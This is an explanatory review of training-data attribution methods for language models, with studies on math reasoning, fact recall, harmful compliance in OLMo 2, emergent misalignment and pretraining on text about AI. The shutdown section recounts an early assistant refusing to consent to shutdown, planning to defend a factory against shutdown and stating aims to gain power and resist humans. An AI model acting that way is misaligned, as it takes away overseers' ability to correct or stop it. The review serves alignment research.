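Ruis and colleagues removed documents according to their influence scores from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, then retrained the model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same amount of data at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the method, but they did not repeat the pretraining to test their rankings of pretraining data. Later results are also a reason for caution, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded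 only weakly to the effects of changing a language model's training data.

### How many texts contribute to one answer

In Grosse and colleagues' results, an influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole response by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Across the eight queries they plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. If a reply has 60 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the reply's log-probability is about −42, so a text with an influence of 0.1 accounts for very little of it. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these responses from many texts.

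The contributions were still very unequal. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12 and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The team calls this a crude measure, partly because it ignores negative influence. In a scan of 10 million sequences, the top 1% is 100,000 sequences, too many for a person to read. The highest scores also followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. For several queries, the fitted distribution had infinite variance. Searching more text would therefore probably turn up sequences with even higher scores, and the team expects that it missed some.

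This is good evidence that the replies were not copied from a few documents. It does not show what would happen if a developer deleted the top 1%, because the model might learn the same thing from the remaining texts.

### Shared words and shared themes

As models grew, the highest-ranked text overlapped with the response less in wording and more in subject or theme. The table shows some of the examples Grosse and colleagues published, with the influence of each text in brackets.

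| Response | Text for the 810-million-parameter model | Text for the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a deal that trades some harm for more helpfulness | A comment about parody that contains the phrase "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | An article on how to design safe objectives for AI agents (0.126) |
| States a goal of gaining power and resources | Advice on Minecraft servers, including defending yourself against hostile players (0.229) | An essay on machines that would disable their own off switches (0.088) |
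| Works out how many clips someone sold | A legal dispute over clips in an elevator accident (0.411) | An explanation of averages that counts several girls' friends (0.081) |

The team chose some of these examples for illustration, so they can mislead. The passage about averages ranked second for its query, and the team reached the elevator case only after skipping five sequences that mostly repeated words such as "add". It also set aside sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens. These often looked irrelevant, but the team could not tell whether they were errors or real influences.

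The pattern extends beyond single examples. One query was a comic reply that made Justin Bieber prime minister of Canada. For the smallest model, all the top 50 sequences contained words from the reply, such as "Nickelback". For the largest, the top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. The models differed less on simple facts, since even the smallest model's top sequences often contained the answer.

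The comparison is also limited because many of the responses came from an assistant larger than any of the four models, and the smallest model might never have produced them itself. That model's scores show which text would make such a reply more probable, but not necessarily how it learned to give one.

The choice of layers also affected how abstract the top sequences looked. For the reply about gaining power, using only the upper third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers ranked a text about "learning organizations" first, apparently because it contained the words "survive and thrive". Using only the middle third returned the essay about off switches. An analyst who wants evidence of a general concept could get it by choosing the right layers, so analysts should report which layers they used.

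A small 2026 study partly supports the trend with size. Sindlinger and colleagues traced how GPT-2-type models learn that "The boy hurt himself" is correct and "The boy hurt herself" is not. Models trained on less data were influenced more by sentences with the same kind of reflexive pronoun. As the amount of training data increased (along with model size at the top of the range), related sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee" made up more of the ten most influential examples.

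If influence worked the same way for refusals, larger models might draw on text about harm in general, even when it shares no words with the request. But the evidence so far concerns which texts rank as most influential, so it doesn't show that a larger model refuses in a wider range of situations.

### Different languages and reversed word order

Cross-language influence is a more direct test of whether models connect texts by meaning. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and measured how much the same sequences influenced the translated queries. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and increased with model size, which suggests that larger models represent the content of the three languages in partly shared parameters. Two queries are too few to show how widely this holds,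 and one of them was a factual completion about water. The team also did not train on the English text and check whether the Korean answers changed.

Influence depended on word order even in the largest models. The team noticed that for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", influential sequences mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they wrote sentences about invented things, which the models could not have already learned about. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Reworded versions stayed influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence fell, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

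The same pattern appeared in translation. For an English-to-Chinese translation query, the 100 most influential sequences were mostly English text followed by its Chinese translation. In one of them, putting the Chinese first lowered the influence from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers begin processing the preceding text, while its upper layers form detailed predictions of the next words. If so, training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" would change how the lower layers represent the name but wouldn't help the upper layers predict it.

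If this applies to safety training, a harmful request followed by a refusal should influence refusals more than a policy document that puts "decline" before its list of forbidden topics. This prediction extrapolates from results on names and translations. The team also warns that a model might learn to connect the two orders through larger changes that influence functions miss.

### An assistant facing shutdown

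The queries most relevant to safety came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant that sometimes played the part of a misaligned AI. In one conversation, a user said the experiment was over and asked the assistant to consent to being shut down. It declined, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. In another, the user asked it to think "like a superintelligent goal-directed agent" and plan how to make a large number of paperclips. The plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. When a user asked about its goals, the assistant said that it wanted to acquire resources, gain power and defend itself against humans.

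For the shutdown reply, the 52-billion-parameter model's influential sequences were mostly science fiction about AI systems that behave like people and often want to survive. The highest-ranked sequence was a scene in which the ship's computer, Hal, asks why its crew must leave. Another described a man close to death in a desert and did not involve AI. The smallest model's top sequences included a history of Anglican bishops and a report on Israeli coalition politics, which shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the paperclip plan and the stated goals, the largest model's top sequences were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI.

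Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training data at a more abstract level than copying sentences. If it had reached these answers by planning, they would have expected texts about complex plans to rank near the top, but none did. They call this weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan might come from so many texts that none would stand out. A general reluctance to do harm would be hard to trace for the same reason. A few vivid stories could top the ranking even if most of the behavior came from small contributions by millions of ordinary documents.

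The team scored only pretrained models, so the results help explain how the assistant became able to give such a reply, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it instead of agreeing to be shut down. The team also measured influence on that one reply without subtracting influence on an alternative, so a story about a computer and its crew could rank highly even if it also made "I consent" more likely.

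Nobody in the study retrained the model without the science fiction, so its role in the shutdown reply remains a plausible hypothesis. In 2026, the STRIDE method returned a guide to government shutdowns for a defiant sentence from OLMo 2, which looks more like the results for the smallest model in this study. The two cases differ in both model and method, so we can't tell which ranking to trust, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the science-fiction result as settled.

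### Procedures for reasoning, documents for facts

Ruis and colleagues investigated whether a model solves math problems by recalling answers or by applying a learned method. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, a commercial language model, using reasoning and factual questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line for both. Questions within each task had different numbers but could be solved by the same procedure. The factual questions were about things such as the height of the tallest mountain.

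The team scored every document against every question, then compared the scores for each pair of questions. If two slope problems depend on the same knowledge of how to compute a slope, a document that helps with one should also help with the other. They found positive correlations between many questions of the same reasoning type, and these were strongest for slopes in the larger model. In one of the four combinations of model and task, a document's score did not strongly predict its score on another question. Most pairs of factual questions showed almost no correlation, as did most pairs of reasoning questions from different tasks. (The reported p-values, all below 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the reasoning pairs, add little. With 5 million documents, even a correlation of 0.003 would produce one that small.)

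Similar wording could also have produced these correlations. To check, the team repeated the experiment with control questions that looked like the math problems but needed no reasoning, and the correlations mostly disappeared. They attribute most of what they found to the procedure and some of it to how the reasoning steps were laid out.

They then searched each question's top 500 documents for the answer. For factual questions, they found it in 55% of cases with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. But documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Reasoning answers also depended less on any single document, relative to the amount of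 information in the answer.

The absence of answers from the top 500 is evidence against recall only if the sample contained answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample. For the slope and linear equation questions, they found only three such answers in total. The evidence against recall therefore comes mainly from the arithmetic questions, even though the evidence for learned procedures comes mainly from the slope questions.

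Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead rely on rare documents that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed, and that the procedural documents may just be the best of what was left. They think this unlikely because the top documents were so relevant, the scores correlated within tasks and the controls behaved differently. They also consider it implausible that a model would need rare documents for simple subtraction and multiplication. These arguments are reasonable, but a larger search would be more convincing. Also, contrary to expectation, influence in the larger model was more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, although this may have been noise.

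The study supports generalization to new numbers within a familiar kind of problem, but it doesn't show that a procedure carries over to a different kind. Researchers could apply the method to refusals by checking whether the same documents score highly for requests about poison, fraud and burglary. They would need controls that use the wording of a refusal for reasons unrelated to safety, such as "I can't open that file". Without them, a strong correlation might only mean that all the answers begin with "I can't".

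### Stating a fact and influencing its recall

Chang and colleagues measured separately whether a passage states a fact and whether training on it makes the model more likely to give that fact. For each of their 5,415 facts, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar and ten with BM25, a standard keyword search. To measure influence, they trained the finished 8-billion-parameter model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

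Searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences gave these results:

| Passages | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Found by BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 points |
| Found by TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 points |
| Labeled in advance as stating the fact | – | 0.52 points |

Keyword search (BM25) was better at finding sentences that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect. They also had more effect than sentences already known to state the fact. The gap between TrackStar and BM25 was wider in the full pretraining corpus, with a rise of 2.11 points for TrackStar's passages and 0.83 for BM25's.

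Some of the influential passages made an answer more likely without containing the fact. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra is from, the top passage was a recording credit for an orchestra from Amsterdam. Others mentioned a common answer, such as "English", many times. A few seemed to be noise, including a podcast announcement that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

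The test somewhat favors TrackStar, because gradient methods estimate the effect of a small training step and the test measures the effect of a single step. The test also starts from the finished model, so a sentence from which the model learned a fact early in training may have little further effect and could score poorly despite being the original source. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next. Still, the experiment establishes that text stating a fact is often different from text that currently raises the fact's probability.

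The overlap increased with model size and with training, so larger models seemed to rely more on passages that state the fact. This can be consistent with the trend toward abstraction that Grosse and colleagues reported, though the two may look opposed. A model that gets better at using meaning should rely on passages that state a fact when it needs that fact, and on thematically related text when no passage contains the answer.

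Later work has not settled how keyword search compares with gradient methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a keyword-search method, wins on some benchmarks and loses on others. It also finds that repeated information and distracting text make attribution less accurate.

Sindlinger and colleagues criticize the earlier studies of pretraining for never verifying that the highly ranked text had the property responsible for the answer. In 2026 they trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. Removing sentences with words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, lowered accuracy on sentence pairs from 86% to 54%, close to chance. The model had clearly learned the pattern from those sentences, yet at most about half of the ten sentences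 that attribution ranked highest contained it. For reflexive pronouns the figure was only 30%, while keyword search found them every time.

Removing the supporting sentences had a modest effect on factual accuracy. The team deleted every sentence they could identify that named both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, along with many that named only one. On the Wikipedia facts that the corpus covered, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model had learned about 660 of these facts, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 of them right. It may have guessed some, since it chose from a fixed list of answers, and the filter may have missed some sentences. But a search limited to sentences stating the fact would not have explained those 400 correct answers.

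## Checking an attribution by changing the data and retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would behave if it had been trained on different data. Researchers can check the prediction by changing the data, retraining and measuring the behavior. They can remove the examples that an attribution ranks highest, to test whether the behavior still appears without them. Or they can add such examples to the training data of a model that doesn't show the behavior, to test whether they are enough to produce it.

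Removing data and adding it can give different results. Suppose two batches of training data each teach a model to refuse requests about poison. Adding either batch would produce the refusals, but removing one changes nothing because the other remains. Now suppose a batch of short refusals teaches refusal only to a model that has already learned to recognize danger. Removing the batch would end the refusals, but adding it to a model without that background would do little. So data may be a cause of a behavior even if removing it has no effect, and data that can produce a behavior isn't necessarily where the original model learned it.

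Removing any large set of examples shortens training and changes the mix of the remaining data, so a drop in the behavior after removing the top-ranked examples doesn't confirm the ranking. The test needs a comparison model trained with an equally large random set removed. It should also include a model trained with a set chosen by a simple text classifier removed, to show whether the attribution added anything beyond the classifier.

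Each condition needs several training runs. A random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently. The tester also has to measure more than the target behavior, since a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test for harmful compliance.

### The linear datamodeling score

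Removing the top-ranked examples tests one ranking. To compare attribution methods in general, researchers often use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues defined in *TRAK* (2023). They retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and check whether the influence scores predict which subsets produce more of the behavior. The prediction for a subset S is a sum:

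prediction(S) = sum over examples z in S of influence(z)

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the query values measured after retraining. Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

An invented training set has four examples, whose influences on a refusal are 4 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. There are six ways to keep half of the examples.

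| Examples kept | Prediction | Measured probability of refusal | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.62 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.70 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 4 | 0.55 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.40 | 4 | 5 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.45 | 5 | 4 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.20 | 6 | 6 |

Four subsets are one rank away from their predicted place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4. With n subsets,

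LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89

When there is more than one query, researchers average the result over them. The rank correlations given earlier for MAGIC, EK-FAC and STRIDE are scores of this kind. Because only the order counts, a method could predict changes ten times too small and still score 1.

The measured values in the table would be noisy in practice, so researchers retrain on each subset several times and average. To test SOURCE, Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and repeated the training on each with different seeds. Even an average over several runs leaves some noise, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how much it lowers the score. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

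observed score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance caused by the seed divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. The rank correlation falls in much the same way.

The estimated λ for an image classifier was 3.43, so a perfect attribution method would have a measured LDS of 0.48 with one training run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the estimate was 0.39, and the same method would measure 0.85 and 0.96. A low LDS can therefore come from a poor method or from too few retrainings, and scores from different experiments are hard to compare unless both report λ.

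Two runs per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct for it. With this correction, Vary and colleagues matched the accuracy of the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Using few subsets also pulls the score toward zero. If the true score is 0.5, five subsets will give about 0.42 on average, assuming roughly bell-shaped data. On the image classifier, correcting for this made the score from 32 subsets as accurate as one from 96.

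The LDS can't detect effects that individual scores can't express, however many runs it uses. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the examples in a training set can combine in quite different ways and still all get the same score. For example, a model might learn to refuse only if it sees at least one of A and B, which show what harm looks like, and at least one of C and D, which show how to decline. Four of the six possible pairs then teach the model to refuse, and two don't. Each example belongs to two of the working pairs, so all four get equal scores, and adding up the scores predicts the same result for every pair.

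Random subsets also leave out the case that matters most for a claim about origin, in which all the relevant examples are missing. If the training data contain 100 nearly identical refusals, a random half will almost always include between 35 and 65 of them. The model may refuse equally well with any number in that range, and none of the retrainings will show how it behaves without all 100. A claim that particular data caused a behavior therefore requires removing those data, even if a developer reports a high LDS for the attribution method.

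### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

The most thorough test of this kind on a developer's real post-training data concerns the weakness in OLMo 2 described earlier, where the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if a harmless formatting instruction followed it. Xiao and Aranguri made three separate rankings of the 378,341 preference pairs, using activations, the gradient method LESS, and a language-model judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers. For each ranking, they removed the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs and reran preference tuning from the checkpoint before it. In other runs, they kept those pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected answers.

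The table shows the percentage of harmful answers among 100 sampled for each of 120 test prompts. After retraining on the unaltered data, 7.63% of the model's answers were harmful.

| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
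| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing pairs at random had little effect on the rate, while removing pairs chosen by any of the three rankings lowered it, in most cases by half or more. The content of the top pairs may explain why. In each of the five pairs that the activation method ranked highest, the request was for crude, sexual or mocking material, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. The five it ranked lowest trained the model to prefer the refusal.

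Some of the behavior remained after retraining without 30,000 suspect pairs. The model almost never gave harmful answers to these prompts before preference tuning, but it gave them 2.86% of the time after tuning on the remaining data. Other pairs may have trained the same behavior less directly, or preference tuning may weaken refusals somewhat regardless of the data.

The differences between methods are harder to interpret because each number comes from a single training run. Xiao and Aranguri report 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.5 percentage points, calculated by resampling the test prompts. These intervals cover the uncertainty in measuring one trained model but not the variation between training runs. They look narrow even for one model. The interval for the unaltered data is ±0.36 points, but with 12,000 answers chance alone would give about ±0.48, even if every prompt were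 equally likely to produce a harmful answer.

The runs with random removals, together with the run on unaltered data, give a rough idea of the missing variation. Their results range from 6.67% to 8.18%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The fall to 2.86% is far too large to be chance, and the 2.9-point advantage of activations over LESS at 30,000 pairs is probably real. But activations and the judge are only 0.75 points apart, about as much as two runs on the same data might differ. If every condition varies by 0.7 points, detecting a gap that small four times out of five would take about 15 runs per method. At the retraining cost estimated earlier, those runs would cost about $1,800 per method.

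The best method also depends on how many pairs are removed. At 3,000 pairs, under 1% of the data, LESS and the judge both did better than activations. The judge reached 3.48%, and removing more pairs did not improve its result. Activations got slightly lower, to 3.30%, but only after 12,000 pairs were removed. LESS did worse at 30,000 than at 12,000, although the larger set includes the smaller one. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient scores measure local sensitivity and become unreliable further down the ranking, while activation scores reflect similarity in meaning, which remains more reliable. That may be right, but one unlucky run could also account for part of LESS's worse result at 30,000.

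Swapping the answers of 30,000 pairs chosen by activations lowered the rate to 1.66%, the lowest in the table. Xiao and Aranguri describe this as a 78% reduction from the unaltered data. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Random swaps make the preferences less consistent, which presumably weakens everything that preference tuning teaches, including this behavior. The rate with targeted swaps was about two-thirds lower than with random ones. The score on a set of school math problems also fell, from 72.5% to 68.2% with the targeted swaps and to 68.5% with the random ones, so the damage probably came from the number of labels reversed rather than the choice of labels.

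The smaller swaps had less effect than expected. Swapping the judge's top 3,000 pairs lowered the rate only to 6.89%, while removing them lowered it to 3.48%. Adding up influence scores would not have predicted this. If the effects of pairs simply added up, swapping a pair should have about twice the effect of removing it, because a swapped pair pushes against the behavior while a removed pair only stops pushing toward it. Xiao and Aranguri propose that the corrected pairs have to reach a minimum number before they outweigh the noise.

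Removing pairs had fewer side effects. Scores for math and following instructions stayed about the same. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.8% to 9.2% when the team removed 30,000 pairs chosen by activations, but removing random pairs also raised them to 8.8%, so the choice of pairs doesn't seem to explain the increase.

The team also tested a claim about where the harmful pairs came from. Twenty language models had written the answers, so the team counted how often each model's accepted answers appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair containing an answer from the four most overrepresented models. The harmful rate fell to between 1.17% and 3.28%, depending on which ranking they used to pick the four models.

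The lowest of these rates is better than anything in the table, but the removals were very large. The four models behind the 1.17% figure had written the accepted answer in 92,622 pairs, almost a quarter of the dataset, and the team also removed pairs in which they had written the rejected answer. Each ranking picked a different group of four, and the judge's group had no model in common with the group behind the 1.17% figure. Because removing different groups lowered the rate each time, the obvious comparison is removing four models at random, which the published results don't include. Without it, the experiment shows that removing these sources lowers the rate, but not that these models were especially responsible.

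All 120 test prompts came from real users, but they share one format, a harmful request with a constraint added at the end. Xiao and Aranguri repeated the evaluation with more varied instructions and found the same general pattern, though on only ten prompts. A retrained model that complies less with harmful requests in this format may still have learned to comply with them in another.

### Removing and selecting bad advice

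Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models on each altered dataset, combining four sets of starting values with three orders of the data. They needed the repetition because their effects were small. The misalignment test consists of 440 answers, 10 to each of 44 questions. If a model is misaligned 45% of the time, sampling alone gives one test a standard error of about 2.4 points, and any differences between training runs would add to that. With only one pair of models, they could easily have missed the drop from 45% to 40% after they removed the most influential fifth of the career advice. Removing the least influential fifth raised the rate to almost 55%, a change about twice as large.

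Removing a fifth of the data also shortens training by a fifth. To check whether the shorter training affected the results, the team repeated some of the remaining examples so that each model took the same number of training steps. The results hardly changed.

Paulo and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier as a simple alternative to attribution. WildGuard labeled all the training examples harmful, so they ranked the examples by its confidence. Removing the fifth it rated most harmful didn't significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. Influence scores clearly captured something the classifier missed, although Paulo and colleagues note that WildGuard's confidence wasn't calibrated for ranking examples that are all harmful and that a better classifier may exist.

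The comparison came out differently when the training data mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), while EK-FAC scored 0.92. Filtering with either method changed the misalignment rate by about the same amount. This mixture is closer to the situation of a developer looking for a few harmful examples among many harmless ones.

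The team also trained models on selected examples alone to test whether those examples were enough to produce misalignment. One selection of 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, higher than the full dataset did. Another selection of the same size produced only about 20%. When the team divided the ranking into tenths and trained a model on each, the top tenth produced a rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the bottom tenth produced a rate about 20 points below it. The rates in between mostly followed the ranking, which suggests that the scores are informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

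Removal and addition tests have to be read together, as the results for the least influential examples show. Removing the bottom fifth raised misalignment by nearly 10 points, but a model trained only on that fifth still became misaligned. These examples are bad advice that teaches misalignment weakly, and in the full dataset they apparently dilute examples that teach it more strongly. The removal test alone would wrongly suggest that they are harmless or even protect the model.

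Training only on the bottom fifth also lowered the rate of bad answers to career questions, which the dataset teaches directly, from about 95% to just under 80%. Part of the difference may therefore arise because models learn the task faster from influential examples, and the broader misalignment may follow from that. The team also had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, overconfidence and other properties. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing data by these ratings had less effect than choosing it by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing account of what makes an example influential.

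The rankings also depend on the model. Most of the experiments used OLMo 3, and two rankings computed from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 on automotive advice, and some of the correlations on career and educational advice were negative. Filtering OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama models still tended to work, but less well than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Outsiders may have to compute influence on an open model and apply the ranking to a closed one, and these results are a reason to trust such a ranking less. The same concern applies when developers compute influence on a small model to save money.

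### Adding documents about villains

Vetter and colleagues ran an addition test on the web pages that most strongly activated the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment. For each of three patterns, they filtered the 50,000 highest-ranked pages for quality and scored them for misaligned content. A language model then wrote a request for each page that the page could plausibly answer, and the team kept the 1,000 best pairs. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini tidied the page but kept its content and tone. In another, it wrote a new request and answer merely inspired by the page.

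The tidied human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. Most of these runs also made the model incoherent, so the format may have broken the model before the content had any effect. The most informative run is Gemma 3 trained on 500 tidied pages at a low learning rate, because the model stayed coherent. It gave incoherent answers only 4% of the time and misaligned answers 0.83% of the time. Raising the learning rate increased misalignment a little and incoherence a great deal.

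The team fine-tuned a model on the top 1,000 raw pages for each of 23 internal patterns, and in 21 cases the targeted pattern became more active. Someone who had checked only the activations might have concluded that the attribution was correct and complete, even though the same kind of text barely changed the models' behavior.

The newly written dialogues had a larger effect, and those based on the selected pages led to more misaligned answers than those based on random pages. At the highest learning rate, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time after training on dialogues from the selected pages and 3.96% of the time after training on dialogues from random ones. For Gemma 2, the rates were 6.25% and 3.75%. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected pages (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5).

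So the content of the selected pages contributed to the effect. Vetter and colleagues conclude that it accounted for most of the effect, and that the dialogue format and model-written phrasing accounted for the rest. The figures for Gemma 3 fit that conclusion, but those for Gemma 2 don't, since dialogues based on random pages produced more than half of its misalignment. The team used the same random seed in every experiment, so the interval accounts for chance in the sampled answers but not in training. They also compared the selected pages with random pages, not with pages found by a keyword search for villains, so the comparison doesn't show that ranking by internal patterns was necessary.

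It is unclear whether the dialogues worked because they have the form of a request and an answer or because a language model wrote them. The tidied pages had requests too, but a blog post or a description of a film villain is an odd answer to any request. Testing dialogues written by people on the same themes would help separate the two explanations, but the team leaves that for later work.

Even a strong effect would not have shown where the models learned these patterns, because the pages came from a substitute corpus and nobody knows whether the models saw them. An addition test on substitute data can show what kind of text can produce a behavior, but finding out what did produce it would require changing the pretraining data.

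### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did change the pretraining data, but they didn't use an attribution method to choose the changes. They wanted to know whether a model behaves worse because it was trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. Grosse and colleagues' rankings for the assistant that refused to be shut down had raised a similar possibility.

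The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web data. For the second, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI. The list flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, and the team replaced the removed text by repeating documents that had passed the filter. The other two models used the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These included news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI made the misaligned choice in one model's documents and the aligned choice in the other's.

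The team then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option, and told them to answer as an AI assistant. One group of scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and the team had based the synthetic documents on these. The other group came from textbooks on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

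| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned one half the time. A rate of 45% is therefore close to no preference, and the increase to 51% brought the model even closer. The added misaligned documents also made no difference on the textbook scenarios, which gives little support to the idea that a modest number of extra bad examples teaches a general tendency.

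The removal result is better evidence that ordinary text about AI matters, since the rate fell by 14 points in one group of scenarios and 18 in the other. The filter removed both text about villainous machines such as HAL 9000 and general discussion of AI, so the experiment can't show which removal lowered the rate. A model trained on almost no text about AI may answer as it would for a person in the same position. Because the filter removed a whole category, a developer also can't tell from the result whether the documents that an influence function ranks highest would have been the right ones to remove.

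Adding documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and the effect was just as strong on the textbook scenarios, so it is unlikely that the model had only memorized answers to particular scenarios. However, the test offers only two options, and the aligned one resembles what the AI did in millions of training documents. Tice and colleagues call their evaluations simplistic and say the results measure what a model tends to choose, not what it could carry out.

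All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, which changed some of these differences and preserved others. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. But the model that had read extra documents about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary data, reversing their earlier order on the article scenarios. The team suggests that a model with a clearer representation of bad behavior may be easier to train away from it. Someone who ran the retraining test but stopped after pretraining would have wrongly concluded that those documents made the finished assistant more misaligned.

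The timing of the data also mattered. In one variant, the team added about 500 million tokens of aligned synthetic text only at the very end of training, just before post-training. The resulting model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after post-training, not much more than the 13.2% for a model that had received about ten times as much of this text throughout training. Late documents may therefore have more effect than early ones, which influence functions don't account for.

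Each full run took about 20,000 H100 hours, or $50,000 at the price used earlier, and the team could not afford to repeat any of them with another seed. The error bars show variation across eight versions of the prompt, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Chance in training is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 45% to 9%, but it could well explain the rise from 45% to 51%.

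## False signals and the controls that expose them

A ranking of training examples can look convincing and still reflect something other than influence. The software returns a top ten for any query, even when the scores are mostly noise, and readers can usually think of a reason each text belongs there. A control is a comparison that shows what the ranking would look like if a suspected error explained all of it. For example, if a keyword search returns the same list as an influence function, the list is evidence only of shared words. Many controls take far less compute than retraining, so an analyst can run them first.

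### Shared words and shared style

An attribution method should at least beat a keyword search, such as BM25, run with the same query on the same data. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with keyword search and other simple baselines on tracing facts, finding unsafe examples and choosing training data. No method did best on all the tasks.

Keyword search has an advantage in fact tracing because the sentence that states a fact usually repeats names from the query. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by replacing names in the supporting sentences, such as Microsoft with Google. BM25, a keyword search method, then placed only 24 to 31% of the supporting sentences in its top 50, while gradient cosine placed 49 to 63%. In tests that kept the original names, BM25 had often beaten the attribution methods. On the largest model, with eight billion parameters,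 however, a plain gradient dot product found only 23% of the altered sentences, fewer than BM25, and comparing the model's activations worked as well as gradient cosine.

For safety behavior, a similar topic or style can mislead as much as shared words. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless conversations and measured how highly each method ranked them. On their scale, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores less than 0.01. They then repeated the test with harmless data that included safe answers to toxic requests, such as refusals.

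| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, one-billion-parameter Llama | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC, same model | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Activation similarity, eight-billion-parameter Llama | 0.989 | 0.585 |
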